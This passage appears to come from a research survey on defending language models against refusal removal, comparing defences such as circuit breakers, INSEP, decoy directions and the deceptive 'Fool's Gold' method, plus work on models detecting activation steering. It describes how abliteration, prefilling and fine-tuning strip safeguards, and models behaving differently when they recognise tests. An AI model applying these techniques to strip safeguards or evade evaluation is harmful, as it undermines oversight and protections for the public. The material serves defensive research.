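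Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breakers in 2024, and researchers still use them as a standard comparison. The training pushes the model's activations on harmful content until they are roughly perpendicular to those of the original model, so later layers cannot easily turn them into a harmful answer. Representation bending, from 2025, also works during training and moves activations along learned safety directions.

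Muhamed and colleagues tested both methods by ablating each defended model's own refusal direction. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Model | No defence | Circuit breakers | Representation bending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 85.1 | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 84.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-4 9B | 87.0 | 6.5 | 13.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.3 | 35.2 | 81.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.5 | 65.0 | 5.5 |
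| Qwen3 8B | 90.7 | 77.6 | 24.8 |

A defence's success on one model does not reliably predict its success on another. Better tuning might improve the weak results, since the team tried only three to five settings per defence on models other than Llama and was comparing these defences with its own.

The zeros for Yi are misleading because an attacker could succeed without ablation. Plain harmful requests to the unablated models succeeded 27 percent of the time on the original Yi, 50 percent with circuit breakers and 44 percent with representation bending.

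Representation bending resisted harder attacks on Llama better than circuit breakers did. Heretic, an automated removal tool, searched 200 weight edits and kept the most successful. Its success rate was 24 percent against circuit breakers and 1.3 percent against representation bending, compared with 88.7 percent on the undefended model. An attacker who kept re-estimating the refusal direction reached 75 percent against circuit breakers and 58 percent against representation bending. The low figure for circuit breakers in the table also depends on which direction the attacker uses, since the original Llama's direction worked far better in Xie and colleagues' tests.

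The side effects of representation bending vary even more than its protection. The released Llama 3 model that Muhamed and colleagues tested answered 98 percent of harmless XSTest prompts. In tests by Chua and colleagues, a Llama 3.1 8B with the same defence refused 88 percent of such prompts, and a Qwen2.5 7B refused all of them. Refusing every harmless prompt made the Qwen model useless, so its low attack success rate of 1.9 percent has no value. A publisher who adopts the method would need to measure over-refusal on the exact model it plans to release.

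### Tying refusal to the recognition of harm

A model can recognise a request as harmful and answer it anyway, and some jailbreaks exploit this by suppressing one signal and leaving the other. Chua and colleagues designed HARC (short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) to make the two signals appear together. At a chosen layer, let p_harm be the cosine similarity between the activation at the end of the instruction and the harmfulness direction. Let p_ref be the same for the refusal direction at the end of the whole prompt. The training minimises

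max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref) on harmful requests

max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref) on harmless requests

The margin m is the level both signals should reach. Suppose m is 0.5 and a harmful request gives a harm signal of 0.6 but a refusal signal of 0.1. The harm term is then zero and the refusal term is 0.4, so training strengthens refusal and leaves harm recognition alone. On a harmless request, the second line penalises either signal if it is positive.

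Some jailbreaks hide the harm in the prompt so well that the model recognises it only while writing the answer. HARC therefore applies the same losses to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the answer. Two more loss terms train the model to refuse harmful requests and to keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original model's. Because training changes the activations, HARC recomputes the directions every 200 steps and blends the new ones with the old.

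The table gives the average success of four kinds of jailbreak, followed by the share of harmless XSTest prompts refused, in percent.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0 / 10.9 | 63.2 / 9.1 |
| Plain refusal training on HARC's data | 15.7 / 23.9 | 25.7 / 33.9 |
| Circuit breakers | 12.0 / 11.3 | 50.9 / 5.7 |
| HARC | 9.2 / 3.5 | 13.3 / 2.6 |

Plain refusal training on the same data gave less protection and much more over-refusal, so the coupling itself helped. Scores for knowledge, mathematics, coding and conversation hardly changed on average. HARC also worked on Llama 3.1 70B, where three of the four jailbreaks succeeded less than 1 percent of the time.

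HARC remains weak against requests disguised as code. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, these succeeded 35 percent of the time before HARC and 29 percent after. Such requests activate neither direction strongly, so the coupling has little signal to build on. The team suggests including disguised requests when computing the directions, but has not studied this systematically.

HARC is a defence for hosted models. The team tested it against prompts, but not against ablation or attackers who know how it works. They also found that fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples undoes it, which they attribute to the training changing little besides the two directions. The training also aligns the two directions more closely in the late layers, so ablating one may remove more of the other than before. A publisher of open weights would want to check this.

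### Making harmful and harmless requests overlap

INSEP, by Brugere and colleagues, targets the measurement that abliteration depends on. Let r̂ be the difference in means that an attacker would compute, scaled to length 1, and let p = h · r̂ be the strength of an activation along it. The separability of harmful and harmless requests is

d = (mean of p on harmful − mean of p on harmless)² / (variance of p on harmful + variance of p on harmless)

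Suppose p averages 5 on harmful requests and 1 on harmless ones, with a variance of 1 in each group. Then d = 4² / 2 = 8, and the groups hardly overlap. If training lowers the harmful average to 2 and raises both variances to 2, d falls to 1² / 4 = 0.25, and the difference between the averages is small compared with the ordinary variation among prompts. Shrinking all the activations would not change d, because halving them, for example, divides both the squared difference and the variances by four.

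Linear concept erasure can easily drive separability to zero by removing a concept from the activations so thoroughly that no linear classifier can detect it. Brugere and colleagues argue that applying it to refusal would also delete the behaviour, because later layers need some difference between the two kinds of request to treat them differently. INSEP therefore has to remove the difference an attacker measures while leaving one the model can use.

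That is possible because two groups can have the same average and still differ. For example, if half of the harmful requests give a value of 3, the other half give −3, and every harmless request gives 0, then both averages are 0 and the attacker's subtraction gives 0. An MLP, which is not linear, can still respond to any value far from 0. This example is only an illustration, and INSEP's training does not prescribe any particular arrangement.

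The method minimises

λ_d · d/d₀ + λ_r · loss(original refusals) + λ_c · loss(original answers) + λ_p · loss(refusals after a willing opening)

Here d₀ is the separability before training, and the λ values set the weight of each term. The second and third terms preserve the original model's refusals of harmful requests and its answers to harmless ones. The team dropped cases where the original model had behaved wrongly, so that training would not reinforce its mistakes. The last term protects against prefilling by training the model to refuse even when its answer already starts with one of 86 compliant openings.

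At each step the program also picks the harmful and harmless prompts that are easiest to separate. It draws 128 of each kind and finds the axis along which the harmful ones lie farthest from the harmless average, relative to their spread. It then selects the 64 of each kind that this axis separates best. Once the prompts are sorted along the axis, the best selection of each kind is always a run of neighbours, so the program checks only 4,225 combinations instead of about 10³⁷ possible selections for each kind. Drawing a new batch each time keeps the training focused on whatever is still easy to separate.

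The team tested INSEP on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and scored harm from 0 to 1 with an automatic classifier. On Qwen2.5 7B, ablating a single direction gave a harm score of 0.80 without the defence and 0.05 with it. Heretic's search reduced the protection somewhat, giving scores of 0.85 without the defence and 0.17 with it. The MMLU score stayed at 78 percent. In the team's comparison of seven defences, INSEP had the best average of safety and usefulness on every model.

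The attackers mostly estimated the direction from the same prompt collections used to train INSEP, although the protection also held with a separate collection. They recomputed averages on the defended model, but none used gradient descent to search for a new direction, as Wollschläger and colleagues did. Brugere and colleagues describe an attack that matches the spread of the activations as well as their average, but did not run it against INSEP. In the example with 3, −3 and 0, the spread would distinguish the harmful requests from the harmless ones.

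Training that blurs the linear difference between harmful and harmless requests may also stop an operator's harm detector from working, if the detector relies on that difference in the model's activations. The team cites earlier evidence that activations can change enough to evade such detectors while behaviour stays the same. An operator who wants both defences should retrain the detector on the defended model and test it again.

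### Hiding the direction behind another signal

Other defences keep a strong refusal signal but falsify what an attacker measures. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, proposes AMRA, which replaces the signal with a random substitute, or alias. For each matrix that writes to the residual stream, the edit changes an output y to

y′ = y − (r · y) r + (r · y) a

where r is a refusal direction of length 1 and a is the alias, a random vector made of small numbers. The first two terms are ordinary ablation. If a matrix used to write (4, 1), r is (1, 0) and a is (0.02, −0.03), the new output is (0.08, 0.88). Later layers would no longer recognise this as a reason to refuse, so the method also corrects every matrix that takes input from the stream. A least-squares fit makes each of them produce nearly its original output from the altered input. AMRA needs no fine-tuning,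 and the edits are permanent.

Truong reports a refusal score, where higher values mean a stronger tendency to refuse. After abliteration, Gemma 2 9B scored −16.0 without the defence and −1.3 with it, compared with about 7 before any attack. Llama 3 8B scored 5.7 without it and 7.8 with it. Llama lost little ability, but Gemma's score on school mathematics fell from 56 to 34 percent. The paper's rates of harmful answers are at most 2 percent even without any defence, so they evidently describe unabliterated models, and it is unclear how many harmful answers an abliterated AMRA model gives.

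The alias still appears when the refusal signal would have, so an attacker could in principle estimate it like any other direction. The method also depends heavily on tuning. Brugere and colleagues found that nearly half of Qwen2.5 7B's answers were incoherent with the method's default settings.

Decoy Direction Optimization, the defence that Muhamed and colleagues published in September 2026, leaves the real signal in place and adds a larger false one. It takes over a few neurons in the MLPs that contribute little to the model's output. Each reads the strength a of the refusal signal and writes

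s · βa² σ(βa) · u

where u is a decoy direction perpendicular to refusal, σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, and s and β set the strength. Because of the square, the decoy grows much faster than the signal that triggers it. With s = β = 1, a harmless request with a = 1 produces a decoy of 0.7, and a harmful one with a = 4 produces 15.7. The two requests differ by 3 along the refusal direction but by 15 along the decoy. The direction an attacker computes from them has an overlap of only about 0.2 with refusal, on a scale where 1 would mean they were the same.

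The team proves a general version of this bound, but it covers only the overlap between directions, not the model's behaviour, so removing the combined direction could still disturb refusal. With random decoys, ablation still succeeded on 72.3 percent of requests in Llama 3 8B, compared with 85.1 percent without a defence. The decoys work only after optimisation, which simulates the attack and adjusts the decoy directions so that the ablated model's outputs stay close to those of the defended one. Other terms in the objective preserve refusals and harmless answers, and one rewards refusing from the first word, because the model could otherwise learn to begin by agreeing and then decline mid-sentence.

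Optimised decoys reduced the success rate of ablation to 1.8 percent in Llama and to at most 8 percent in five other model families. Each run took about two minutes on one GPU. Heretic's success rate on Llama fell from 88.7 to 18 percent, whereas models trained with latent adversarial training or ReFAT still gave harmful answers to 82 and 85 percent of requests, respectively, after Heretic was applied. The share of harmless XSTest prompts answered fell from 94.8 to 91.6 percent. A further edit to reduce over-refusal raised it to 99.2 percent, but raised Heretic's success rate to 22.3 percent.

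The decoys work less well against an attacker who removes many directions at once. In one test, the attack's success rate rose from 4 percent with one direction removed to 39 percent with sixteen. More decoy directions help, but for a fixed total strength B, the weakest of k decoys can have a strength of at most B/√k, so with four decoys the weakest is at most half as strong as a single decoy could be. In another test, using four groups of decoys instead of one raised the success rate of removing a single direction from 10 to 27 percent. The publisher therefore has to guess which attack to prepare for. An attacker who kept re-estimating the direction eventually succeeded on 65 percent of requests, even against a version with eight groups.

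*Bait-and-Recover* (2026) describes a defence that adds a small component, the bait, to make activations for harmful and harmless prompts harder to separate at the point where the attacker reads them. A second component in the next layer brings the activations back towards their original values. The bait is trained only to disrupt the attacker's measurement, and the second component only to restore the activations. If the bait were also trained to restore them, it would learn to leave them unchanged. The finished weights include both components.

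The team tested the method on four Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Heretic searched for the edit that left the fewest refusals without changing answers to harmless prompts by more than a set amount. After the best edit, the undefended models refused an average of 16 percent of harmful requests, and the defended models refused 72 percent. When the limit on changes to harmless answers was ten times looser, the defended models refused 54 percent. Under a stricter limit, Qwen3 4B refused less often with the defence (78 percent) than without it (97 percent). General abilities barely changed, except that the smallest Gemma model lost 4 points in instruction following.

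*Bait-and-Recover* tests only attackers who subtract averages, which is the measurement its bait is designed to spoil. It lists medians and principal components as untested alternatives and does not claim to protect against fine-tuning.

### When the attacker stops looking for a direction

There is a good practical case for hiding the signal. People who remove refusal mostly use public tools, which estimate a direction from a difference in averages. A defence that takes minutes to apply and makes these tools fail would stop many casual attempts. Muhamed and colleagues design their method for attackers who will run and adapt scripts but will not fine-tune the model. They present it as a way to make removal harder, not as a guarantee.

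The objection to hiding the signal is that a model that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones must still process the two differently somewhere, and an attacker can change that processing without knowing where it happens. Arbitrary-Rank Ablation already does this, and none of the papers on hidden signals reports a test against it. Fine-tuning doesn't require an estimate of a direction either. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning on Llama 3.2 1B, Brugere and colleagues measured a harm score of 0.72 with INSEP and 0.73 without any defence. The other six defences they tested also scored within 0.07 of the undefended model.

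Even attackers who keep using a direction can often overcome a simple disguise. When Muhamed and colleagues rotated the refusal direction, ablation succeeded on 68 percent of requests once the attacker had recomputed the direction. Another linear disguise failed 92 percent of the time. Disguises that last longer rely on nonlinear responses, which a difference in averages describes poorly. A tool that measures something else may describe them better, and once its developer has worked out how, everyone can use it.

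Disguising the refusal signal is pointless if the original model is public, because an attacker can edit the original instead. Truong therefore recommends AMRA only before a model's first release. Muhamed and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't access the undefended model, but they suggest that hosting sites could apply their method to the models they distribute. This would help only if no copy existed elsewhere.

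The objection seems stronger than the case for hiding against a determined attacker, and weaker against a casual one. A developer releasing a new model loses little by adding a disguise that passes its tests for ability and over-refusal, but should not count the disguise when deciding whether the model is safe enough to publish. Spreading refusal has a better chance of lasting, because a successful attack may then damage the model. Heretic's low success against representation bending in Llama also suggests this. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that training had distributed refusal across many weights, though they did not test this explanation.

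### Wrong answers instead of refusals

*Fool's Gold*, by Mark Russinovich of Microsoft, assumes that the attacker will remove refusal. It trains the model to then answer hazardous requests fluently and confidently, but with a critical mistake. Not every answer has to be wrong, because acting on any of them is risky if many are wrong and the attacker can't tell which.

Training simulates abliteration while the model runs and rewards false answers only during the simulated attack. Separate training terms, computed without the attack, preserve refusals and harmless answers. In later rounds, the program samples answers from the attacked model and trains it to prefer those with a fatal flaw over those that would work.

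A side experiment on Qwen3 14B tested whether a behaviour can depend on the attack in this way, using a harmless marker phrase in place of false answers. After training under simulated abliteration, the model wrote the phrase in 0.55 percent of its answers before a real abliteration and 99.98 percent after it. After ordinary training, it wrote the phrase in 78 percent of its answers before the attack and 0.14 percent after it.

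The main tests used requests about chemical and biological hazards. GPT-4.1 judged a flaw fatal if the procedure would fail as written and a layperson would not know why. Seven of eight models met the targets set in advance, and the table below gives results for four of the seven, in percent. The last column shows the share of 24 requests per model for which an attacker could assemble a fully correct procedure by sampling 64 answers and taking the most common value for each step.

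| Model after abliteration | Fatal flaws, no defence | Fatal flaws, *Fool's Gold* | Correct procedure from 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 18.6 | 89.9 | 8.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.8 | 85.7 | 25.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45.2 | 72.6 | no valid measurement |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 13.0 | 50.8 | 62.5 |

Half of Qwen3.5 27B's answers were wrong, but the mistakes varied while the correct values recurred, so the attacker recovered the correct values by taking a vote across answers. The defence works better when the model repeats the same mistakes. On a larger set of requests, the voting attacker accepted 15 procedures from Qwen3 14B as reliable, and 10 of them contained a critical error.

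Outside information weakens the defence. Fine-tuning the attacked Qwen3 14B on 100 answers from another abliterated model reduced the rate of fatal flaws from 83 to 30 percent. The repaired model still gave fewer correct details than an undefended one, and an attacker who can do this already has another model that answers such requests. As with the disguises, the defence is useless if the attacker can get a public copy of the original model. The defence also does nothing against jailbreak prompts, which leave the weights unchanged. When such prompts got past refusal in the defended Qwen3 14B, its answers were about as accurate as the original model's.

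This defence makes a model deceive its user, which no other method in this section does. The deception is arguably fair, because the published model still refuses hazardous requests and is meant to give false answers only after someone has removed its refusals. The developer can also be honest about the defence, since knowing that some answers are false doesn't reveal which ones.

But many people who run an edited model did not edit it themselves, and some may neither know about the hidden defence nor intend any harm. The false answers also spread beyond their intended subject, chemical and biological weapons. On 200 harmful requests about other subjects, the attacked Qwen3 14B made fatal errors in 41 percent of answers, compared with 8 percent without the defence. Even the unedited gpt-oss-20b gave a specific wrong value about 5 points more often on questions about ordinary laboratory protocols,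 so the defence could mislead people who had done nothing to trigger it.

False instructions can also be dangerous. In an audit of flawed answers, the mistakes could have made the procedure more hazardous in 6.9 percent of those from defended models, compared with 1.3 percent of the naturally flawed answers from undefended ones. The defence also makes a model harder to trust, because the training plants a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular condition occurs, as a malicious backdoor does. Users who accept one such mechanism have to take the developer's word that there are no others.

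*Fool's Gold* requires disclosure and a record of each model's origin for deployment, and says safe use would need closer control of the false content than the method achieves. Until developers have that control, the method is hard to recommend for a general-purpose release. Extended refusals and decoys may fail to stop an attacker, but they do not make the model give false answers.

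## Whether a model can notice steering and resist it

In principle, a model could also protect its refusals by noticing that someone had added a vector to its activations and refusing for that reason, or at least warning the operator. It would also have to keep the steering from changing its answer. Some models can detect added vectors, and training makes them much better at it, but so far detection has not helped them resist the steering.

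### Noticing without special training

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models notice when a concept is added to their activations. Lindsey computed vectors for 50 random words, added them one at a time, and asked the model whether it detected an "injected thought". A trial counted as a success only if the model named the right concept and said it had detected something before mentioning the word. Otherwise, it could have worked out the answer from its own text. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded most often, about 20 percent of the time at the best layer and strength. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without a vector.

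The failures matter more for defence. With a vector for "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm, so the vector changed the model's answer without the model reporting it. Lindsey also told the models that he might inject thoughts, which an attacker would not do. When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested it had noticed the vector.

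Lindsey also tested prefilling by putting an unrelated word into Opus 4.1's answer. When he asked about the word, the model called it an accident. If he had also added the word's vector to the earlier activations, the model accepted the word as intentional. Someone with access to the activations may therefore be able to hide from the model that its answer was prefilled.

A small model that says "yes" when asked whether it notices steering may not have detected anything. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that steering Llama-3.1-8B pushed it just as much towards "yes" on unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Lindsey found no such bias in Opus 4.1 at the strength he used. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that even when open models notice that something was injected, they often name the wrong concept.

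*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B detects a steering vector. By default, a group of features in its later layers pushes the model to answer "no". Adding a vector activates many features in earlier layers, and each slightly suppresses this group. When the researchers reset the top features in the group to their normal values during steering, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent.

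Ablating the refusal direction in the same model raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 percent. The researchers suggest that refusal training teaches models to deny having thoughts, which also suppresses accurate reports of steering. Ablation does not help an operator who wants to keep the model's refusals, because it removes them.

A model may also notice steering that has already stopped. *Latent Introspection* (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first part of a conversation, so any later detection had to rely on the KV cache. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, adding accurate information about how introspection works to the prompt raised detection in this experiment from 0.3 to 39.9 percent. The setup resembles a latent handoff, except that the model computed the cache itself. It remains to be tested whether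 a target model can tell that a de-aligned source model supplied its cache.

### Training a model to report steering

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven chat models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to report added steering vectors. In three quarters of the detection examples, they added the vector for one of 500 concepts, and the model had to name the concept, sometimes when the prompt suggested a different one. In the rest, they added random noise or nothing, and the model had to report no injection. Training took about four hours per model on one GPU.

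They then tested the models on 121 new concepts. Qwen 2.5 32B did best, detecting 95.5 percent of the vectors, up from 7.9 percent before training, and naming the concept in 71.2 percent of trials. Four other models detected more than 85 percent, but DeepSeek 7B detected only 50 percent and Llama 3 8B 43 percent.

None of the seven models gave a false alarm in the main test, which used 125 prompts without a vector. That sample is too small to rule out a low false-alarm rate. A separate test of Gemma 2 9B at different token positions gave rates of 4 to 6 percent. Even at 1 percent, an operator would get 1,000 false alarms for every 100,000 ordinary requests.

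The training can also badly damage a model. Gemma's score on school mathematics fell from 82.8 to 13.0 percent, and its MMLU score fell from 73.9 to 51.1. Halving the strength of the trained changes brought the mathematics score back to 78.1 percent but reduced detection to 43 percent.

### Why detection depends on the vector

Fonseca Rivera and Africa explain detection with a standard result from statistics. If v is the vector to look for, μ the usual activation for the prompt, and Σ a matrix that describes how activations normally vary, the best test computes the score

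s = vᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h′ − μ)

and reports steering when the score is high enough. Adding v at strength α makes the score stand out from normal variation by

α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v).

Detection should therefore rise sharply once the steering is strong enough, and it did in Gemma. The model detected none of the vectors at strength 0.5, 56 percent at strength 1 and 94 percent at strength 2.

The score also depends on the direction of the added vector. Suppose activations have a variance of 1 in every direction, and v has length 1. Adding v at strength 4 raises the score by 4. Adding another vector of length 1 that has a cosine similarity of 0.25 to v, at the same strength, raises it by only 1, which is no more than ordinary variation.

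Gemma showed the same pattern when the researchers computed the concept vectors in other ways and scaled them all to the same length.

| How the vector was computed | Cosine similarity to the training method's vector | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, as in training | 1.00 | 89% |
| Linear classifier (logistic regression) | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
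| Linear discriminant | 0.24 | 9% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

The trained model detects vectors that resemble those it was trained on, rather than interference in general. This is a serious weakness for protecting refusal because very different vectors can suppress it, as Cheng and colleagues found. In Gemma, the concept vectors with similarities below 0.3 went almost entirely undetected, so an attacker could probably find a vector that suppresses refusal without triggering a report.

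### Detection without resistance

The study also tested whether the trained models resisted steering better. The researchers computed a compliance vector from 50 pairs of examples of a model complying with or refusing a harmful request. They gave Qwen 2.5 32B 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. The figures are the percentage of requests it complied with.

| Steering strength | Original model | Model trained to detect steering |
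|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 23 |
| 4 | 2 | 34 |
| 8 | 4 | 37 |
| 16 | 13 | 49 |
| 32 | 19 | 55 |

Under steering, the trained model complied 32 to 36 percentage points more often than the original. Most of this gap, 22 points, existed before steering. The trained model was also easier to steer, since the vector at its highest strength raised compliance by 32 points in the trained model and by 18 in the original. The figures measure refusal better than harm, because the automatic judge only checked for patterns that distinguish compliance from refusal.

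Steering towards wrong answers to factual questions gave a similar result. In all five models tested, detection training made the steering succeed more often, by 4 to 25 points. One reason is that the original models often produced gibberish under strong steering, while the trained ones gave the wrong answer fluently. At the highest strength, 55 percent of the original Qwen 32B's answers were incoherent.

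Fonseca Rivera and Africa give two explanations for why detection did not help. The first is that a model uses different computations to report steering and to write its answer. In Gemma, the later layers gradually rotate different concept vectors towards one shared direction, which makes the model report that it detects something. This process does not remove the vector or its effect on other answers.

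The second explanation is that fine-tuning weakens refusal, even when the training data contain nothing harmful. This fits the 23 percent compliance without steering. The model's failure to use its ability to detect steering cannot explain that compliance. Training a copy of the model on only the ordinary instructions from the same data would show how much of the damage comes from learning to detect vectors.

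The researchers think that resistance needs its own training objective, such as giving the right answer despite an added vector. Latent adversarial training and ReFAT already do this for refusal, without teaching the model to report anything. In a forum post about *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa write that they struggled to keep models fluent when they tried to train them to reject steering. They do not expect the gap between detection and resistance to persist in a sufficiently advanced model, but they have not tested one.

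### Recovering from irrelevant steering

A model can sometimes recover from steering without being trained to. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards unrelated topics. They took the steering vectors from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, each ideally tied to one recognisable concept. They set each vector's strength so that the model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100.

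In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while a steering vector pushed it towards writing about body positions. It began to write about standing and sitting, broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then explained probability, although the vector was still active. The second attempt scored 75, compared with 0 for the first.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4 percent of steered trials, and its final attempt was better than its first in 3.8 percent. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, improved on their first attempt in less than 1 percent of steered trials. No model restarted in the 7,892 trials without steering. When the prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and return to the subject if it noticed itself drifting, it restarted in 31.7 percent of trials and improved in 14.8 percent. The instruction made restarts more frequent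 but not more successful, since about half succeeded either way. These figures count only recoveries that the model announces, so they may miss some.

McKenzie and colleagues identified 26 features whose activity differed between on-topic and off-topic answers. Setting them to zero reduced restarts from 7.4 to 5.5 percent and successful recoveries from 3.8 to 2.8 percent. Doing the same to random features with similar activity did not reduce recovery. The 26 features therefore contribute to recovery, but most recoveries still happened without them. About half of the features were more active when the answer was on topic, so the researchers do not claim to have found a dedicated monitoring mechanism.

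The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on invented examples of a model going off topic, acknowledging the mistake and then answering correctly. The more of these examples the training included, the more often the model restarted its answer under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the answer did not rise. The team did not steer the model during this training, and doing so might work better.

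The model may notice that its answer has gone off topic by reading what it has written. An unsteered Llama-3.3-70B, given the off-topic opening of a steered answer, restarted in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, and about 95 percent of those restarts succeeded. Steering reduced both rates. In the matching steered runs, the model restarted in 2 to 3 percent of cases, and about half of those restarts succeeded.

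The model's ability to read its own text is a weaker explanation for how it then stays on topic while the vector is still active. The team compared steered continuations under three conditions, scoring their relevance on a separate scale. The average score was 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage of matching length, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. The correction may be more helpful text than an ordinary passage, or it may trigger some internal resistance, but the experiment can't show which.

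### When the vector targets refusal

McKenzie and colleagues steered models only towards irrelevant topics, and they explicitly leave safety-relevant steering as an open question. A harmful answer to a harmful request is on topic, unlike an answer about body positions to a question about probability, so a model that relies on noticing irrelevant answers would not be prompted to stop.

Tests that target refusal show little sign of such recovery. Agarwal and colleagues steered a compressed version of Llama-3.3-70B, the model that recovered most often from irrelevant steering, and it complied with more than 80% of harmful requests. Yang and colleagues found more resistance in a reasoning model, but only while it could read the reasoning it had written before the steering began.

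Xie and colleagues found that training a model to break off a harmful answer gave little protection against ablation on its own. A publisher should therefore count a model's reports of steering or its spontaneous restarts as protection only if the model also refuses harmful requests when steered with vectors aimed at refusal.

### Steering that developers want to keep

Developers and testers steer models too, partly because a model may behave better when it recognises a safety test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua et al. (2026) trained a model to use a particular coding style more in tests than in deployment. Steering with a vector computed before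 that training still made the model behave in tests as it would in deployment. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic used steering in its pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reduce how often the model said it was being tested.

A model that could resist steering might cancel these vectors as well, and the test would again measure how it behaves when it knows it is being tested. Detection alone could also spoil the test. Fonseca Rivera and Africa worry that a model that notices a vector may become more suspicious that it is being evaluated.

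*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post, argues that models' resistance to steering could soon become a practical problem. Its author tried to steer Gemma 3 models into calling a caracara, a kind of falcon, an owl. The smaller models gave the wrong answer, but the larger ones became incoherent before they did. Commenters objected that the test used only the simplest kind of steering, and the author agreed that better methods deserve testing. The author thinks larger models may just store facts more redundantly, which would not make their refusals harder to steer. Llama-3.3-70B's high compliance when steered against refusal suggests that size alone does not protect a model's refusals.

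Steering can also be a safeguard in a deployed model. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic announced that in a narrow set of cases Claude Fable 5 would use steering, without telling the user, to avoid helping to develop frontier models. After strong criticism, the company changed this within 48 hours, and its revised system card describes a fallback to an Opus model instead. Activation capping, which keeps a model near its assistant persona, also changes activations while the model runs. A model that resisted all such changes could undo this protection.

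McKenzie and colleagues argue that a model cannot tell a helpful steering vector from a hostile one. General resistance to steering therefore seems a poor choice for a hosted model. Outsiders cannot reach its activations while the operator's security holds, so the operator would gain little protection and might lose a useful way to test and correct the model. The publisher of an open-weight model has more to gain, because anyone can steer the model, but an attacker can also edit the weights or choose a vector that the model does not detect.

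Training that protects only refusals from disturbance avoids much of this conflict, because the model does not have to resist steering for other purposes. The training may still affect those other uses, so a developer who relies on steering in safety tests should check that steering works after training.

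## How to check that a defence works

Several defences looked strong in the paper that introduced them but much weaker when others tested them. In the paper that introduced ReFAT, ablation had a success rate of about 10 percent on Llama 3 8B trained with the defence. When Muhamed and colleagues ran the Heretic tool on a model trained with ReFAT, the model gave harmful answers to 85 percent of requests. A publisher can avoid many such surprises by testing in a fixed order: deciding what access the attacker has, running several kinds of attack, fitting each attack to the finished model, repeating with different random seeds, and scoring the quality of the answers as well as their harm.

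The widest test of this kind is the benchmark that Brugere and colleagues published with their own defence, INSEP, in November 2026. It compares INSEP with ReFAT, ART, AMRA, latent adversarial training, circuit breakers and Booster, a defence designed to resist harmful fine-tuning. The team applied these seven defences to eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and ran five attacks on each result. (AMRA did not fit the architecture of one model, Phi-4.)

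### Settling what the attacker can do

In a test of a hosted model, the attacker should get the same interface as a customer, including prefilling and caches if the service accepts them. In a test of open weights, the attacker should get everything the publisher will release, the original model if it is already public, and plenty of time. In Brugere and colleagues' test of open weights, the attacker chooses which layer to edit and has no limit on computation. The defender acts once, before release, and never sees the attacker's prompts.

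Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model on harmful examples. The team left this attack out of the ranking because none of the seven defences had given much protection against it in a small test. That is a fair reason to exclude it, but a publisher can't ignore the attack, because even the top score in this benchmark is no evidence that a model will still refuse after someone fine-tunes it.

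### Running more than one kind of attack

A defence trained against one attack can fail against a simpler one. Kuo and colleagues showed this in May 2026 for defences against harmful fine-tuning, such as TAR and SEAM. SEAM is meant to make a model lose its general abilities if it is fine-tuned on harmful examples. But if the model already knows the harmful material, an attacker can skip fine-tuning and just remove the model's refusals, which is called abliteration. Across the fine-tuning defences tested on Llama 3.1 8B, abliteration succeeded on 79 to 98 percent of requests (98 percent for SEAM), compared with 99 percent without a defence.

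SEAM made one small Qwen model slightly more vulnerable to prefilling, which succeeded on 34 percent of requests with the defence and 27 percent without it. Attacks can also be more effective when combined. On Llama 3.2 3B with SEAM, abliteration worked on 41 percent of requests and prefilling on 20 percent, but the two together worked on 80 percent.

The INSEP benchmark includes five attacks. Four edit the weights: ordinary ablation, the affine version that restores the harmless average, a method that removes several directions found by grouping activations, and Heretic's automated search. The fifth is prefilling. Each of the other defences had been tested against at most one form of abliteration in its own paper.

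Testing the seven defences against only one attack would have given a misleading ranking. On a harm scale from 0 to 1, latent adversarial training averaged 0.003 under prefilling and 0.04 under the affine edit, the lowest score in both cases. Under Heretic it averaged 0.51, worse than INSEP, AMRA and ART. The benchmark does not include Arbitrary-Rank Ablation, the edit that works without a refusal direction, so a publisher would have to add it.

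### Counting the best of many attempts

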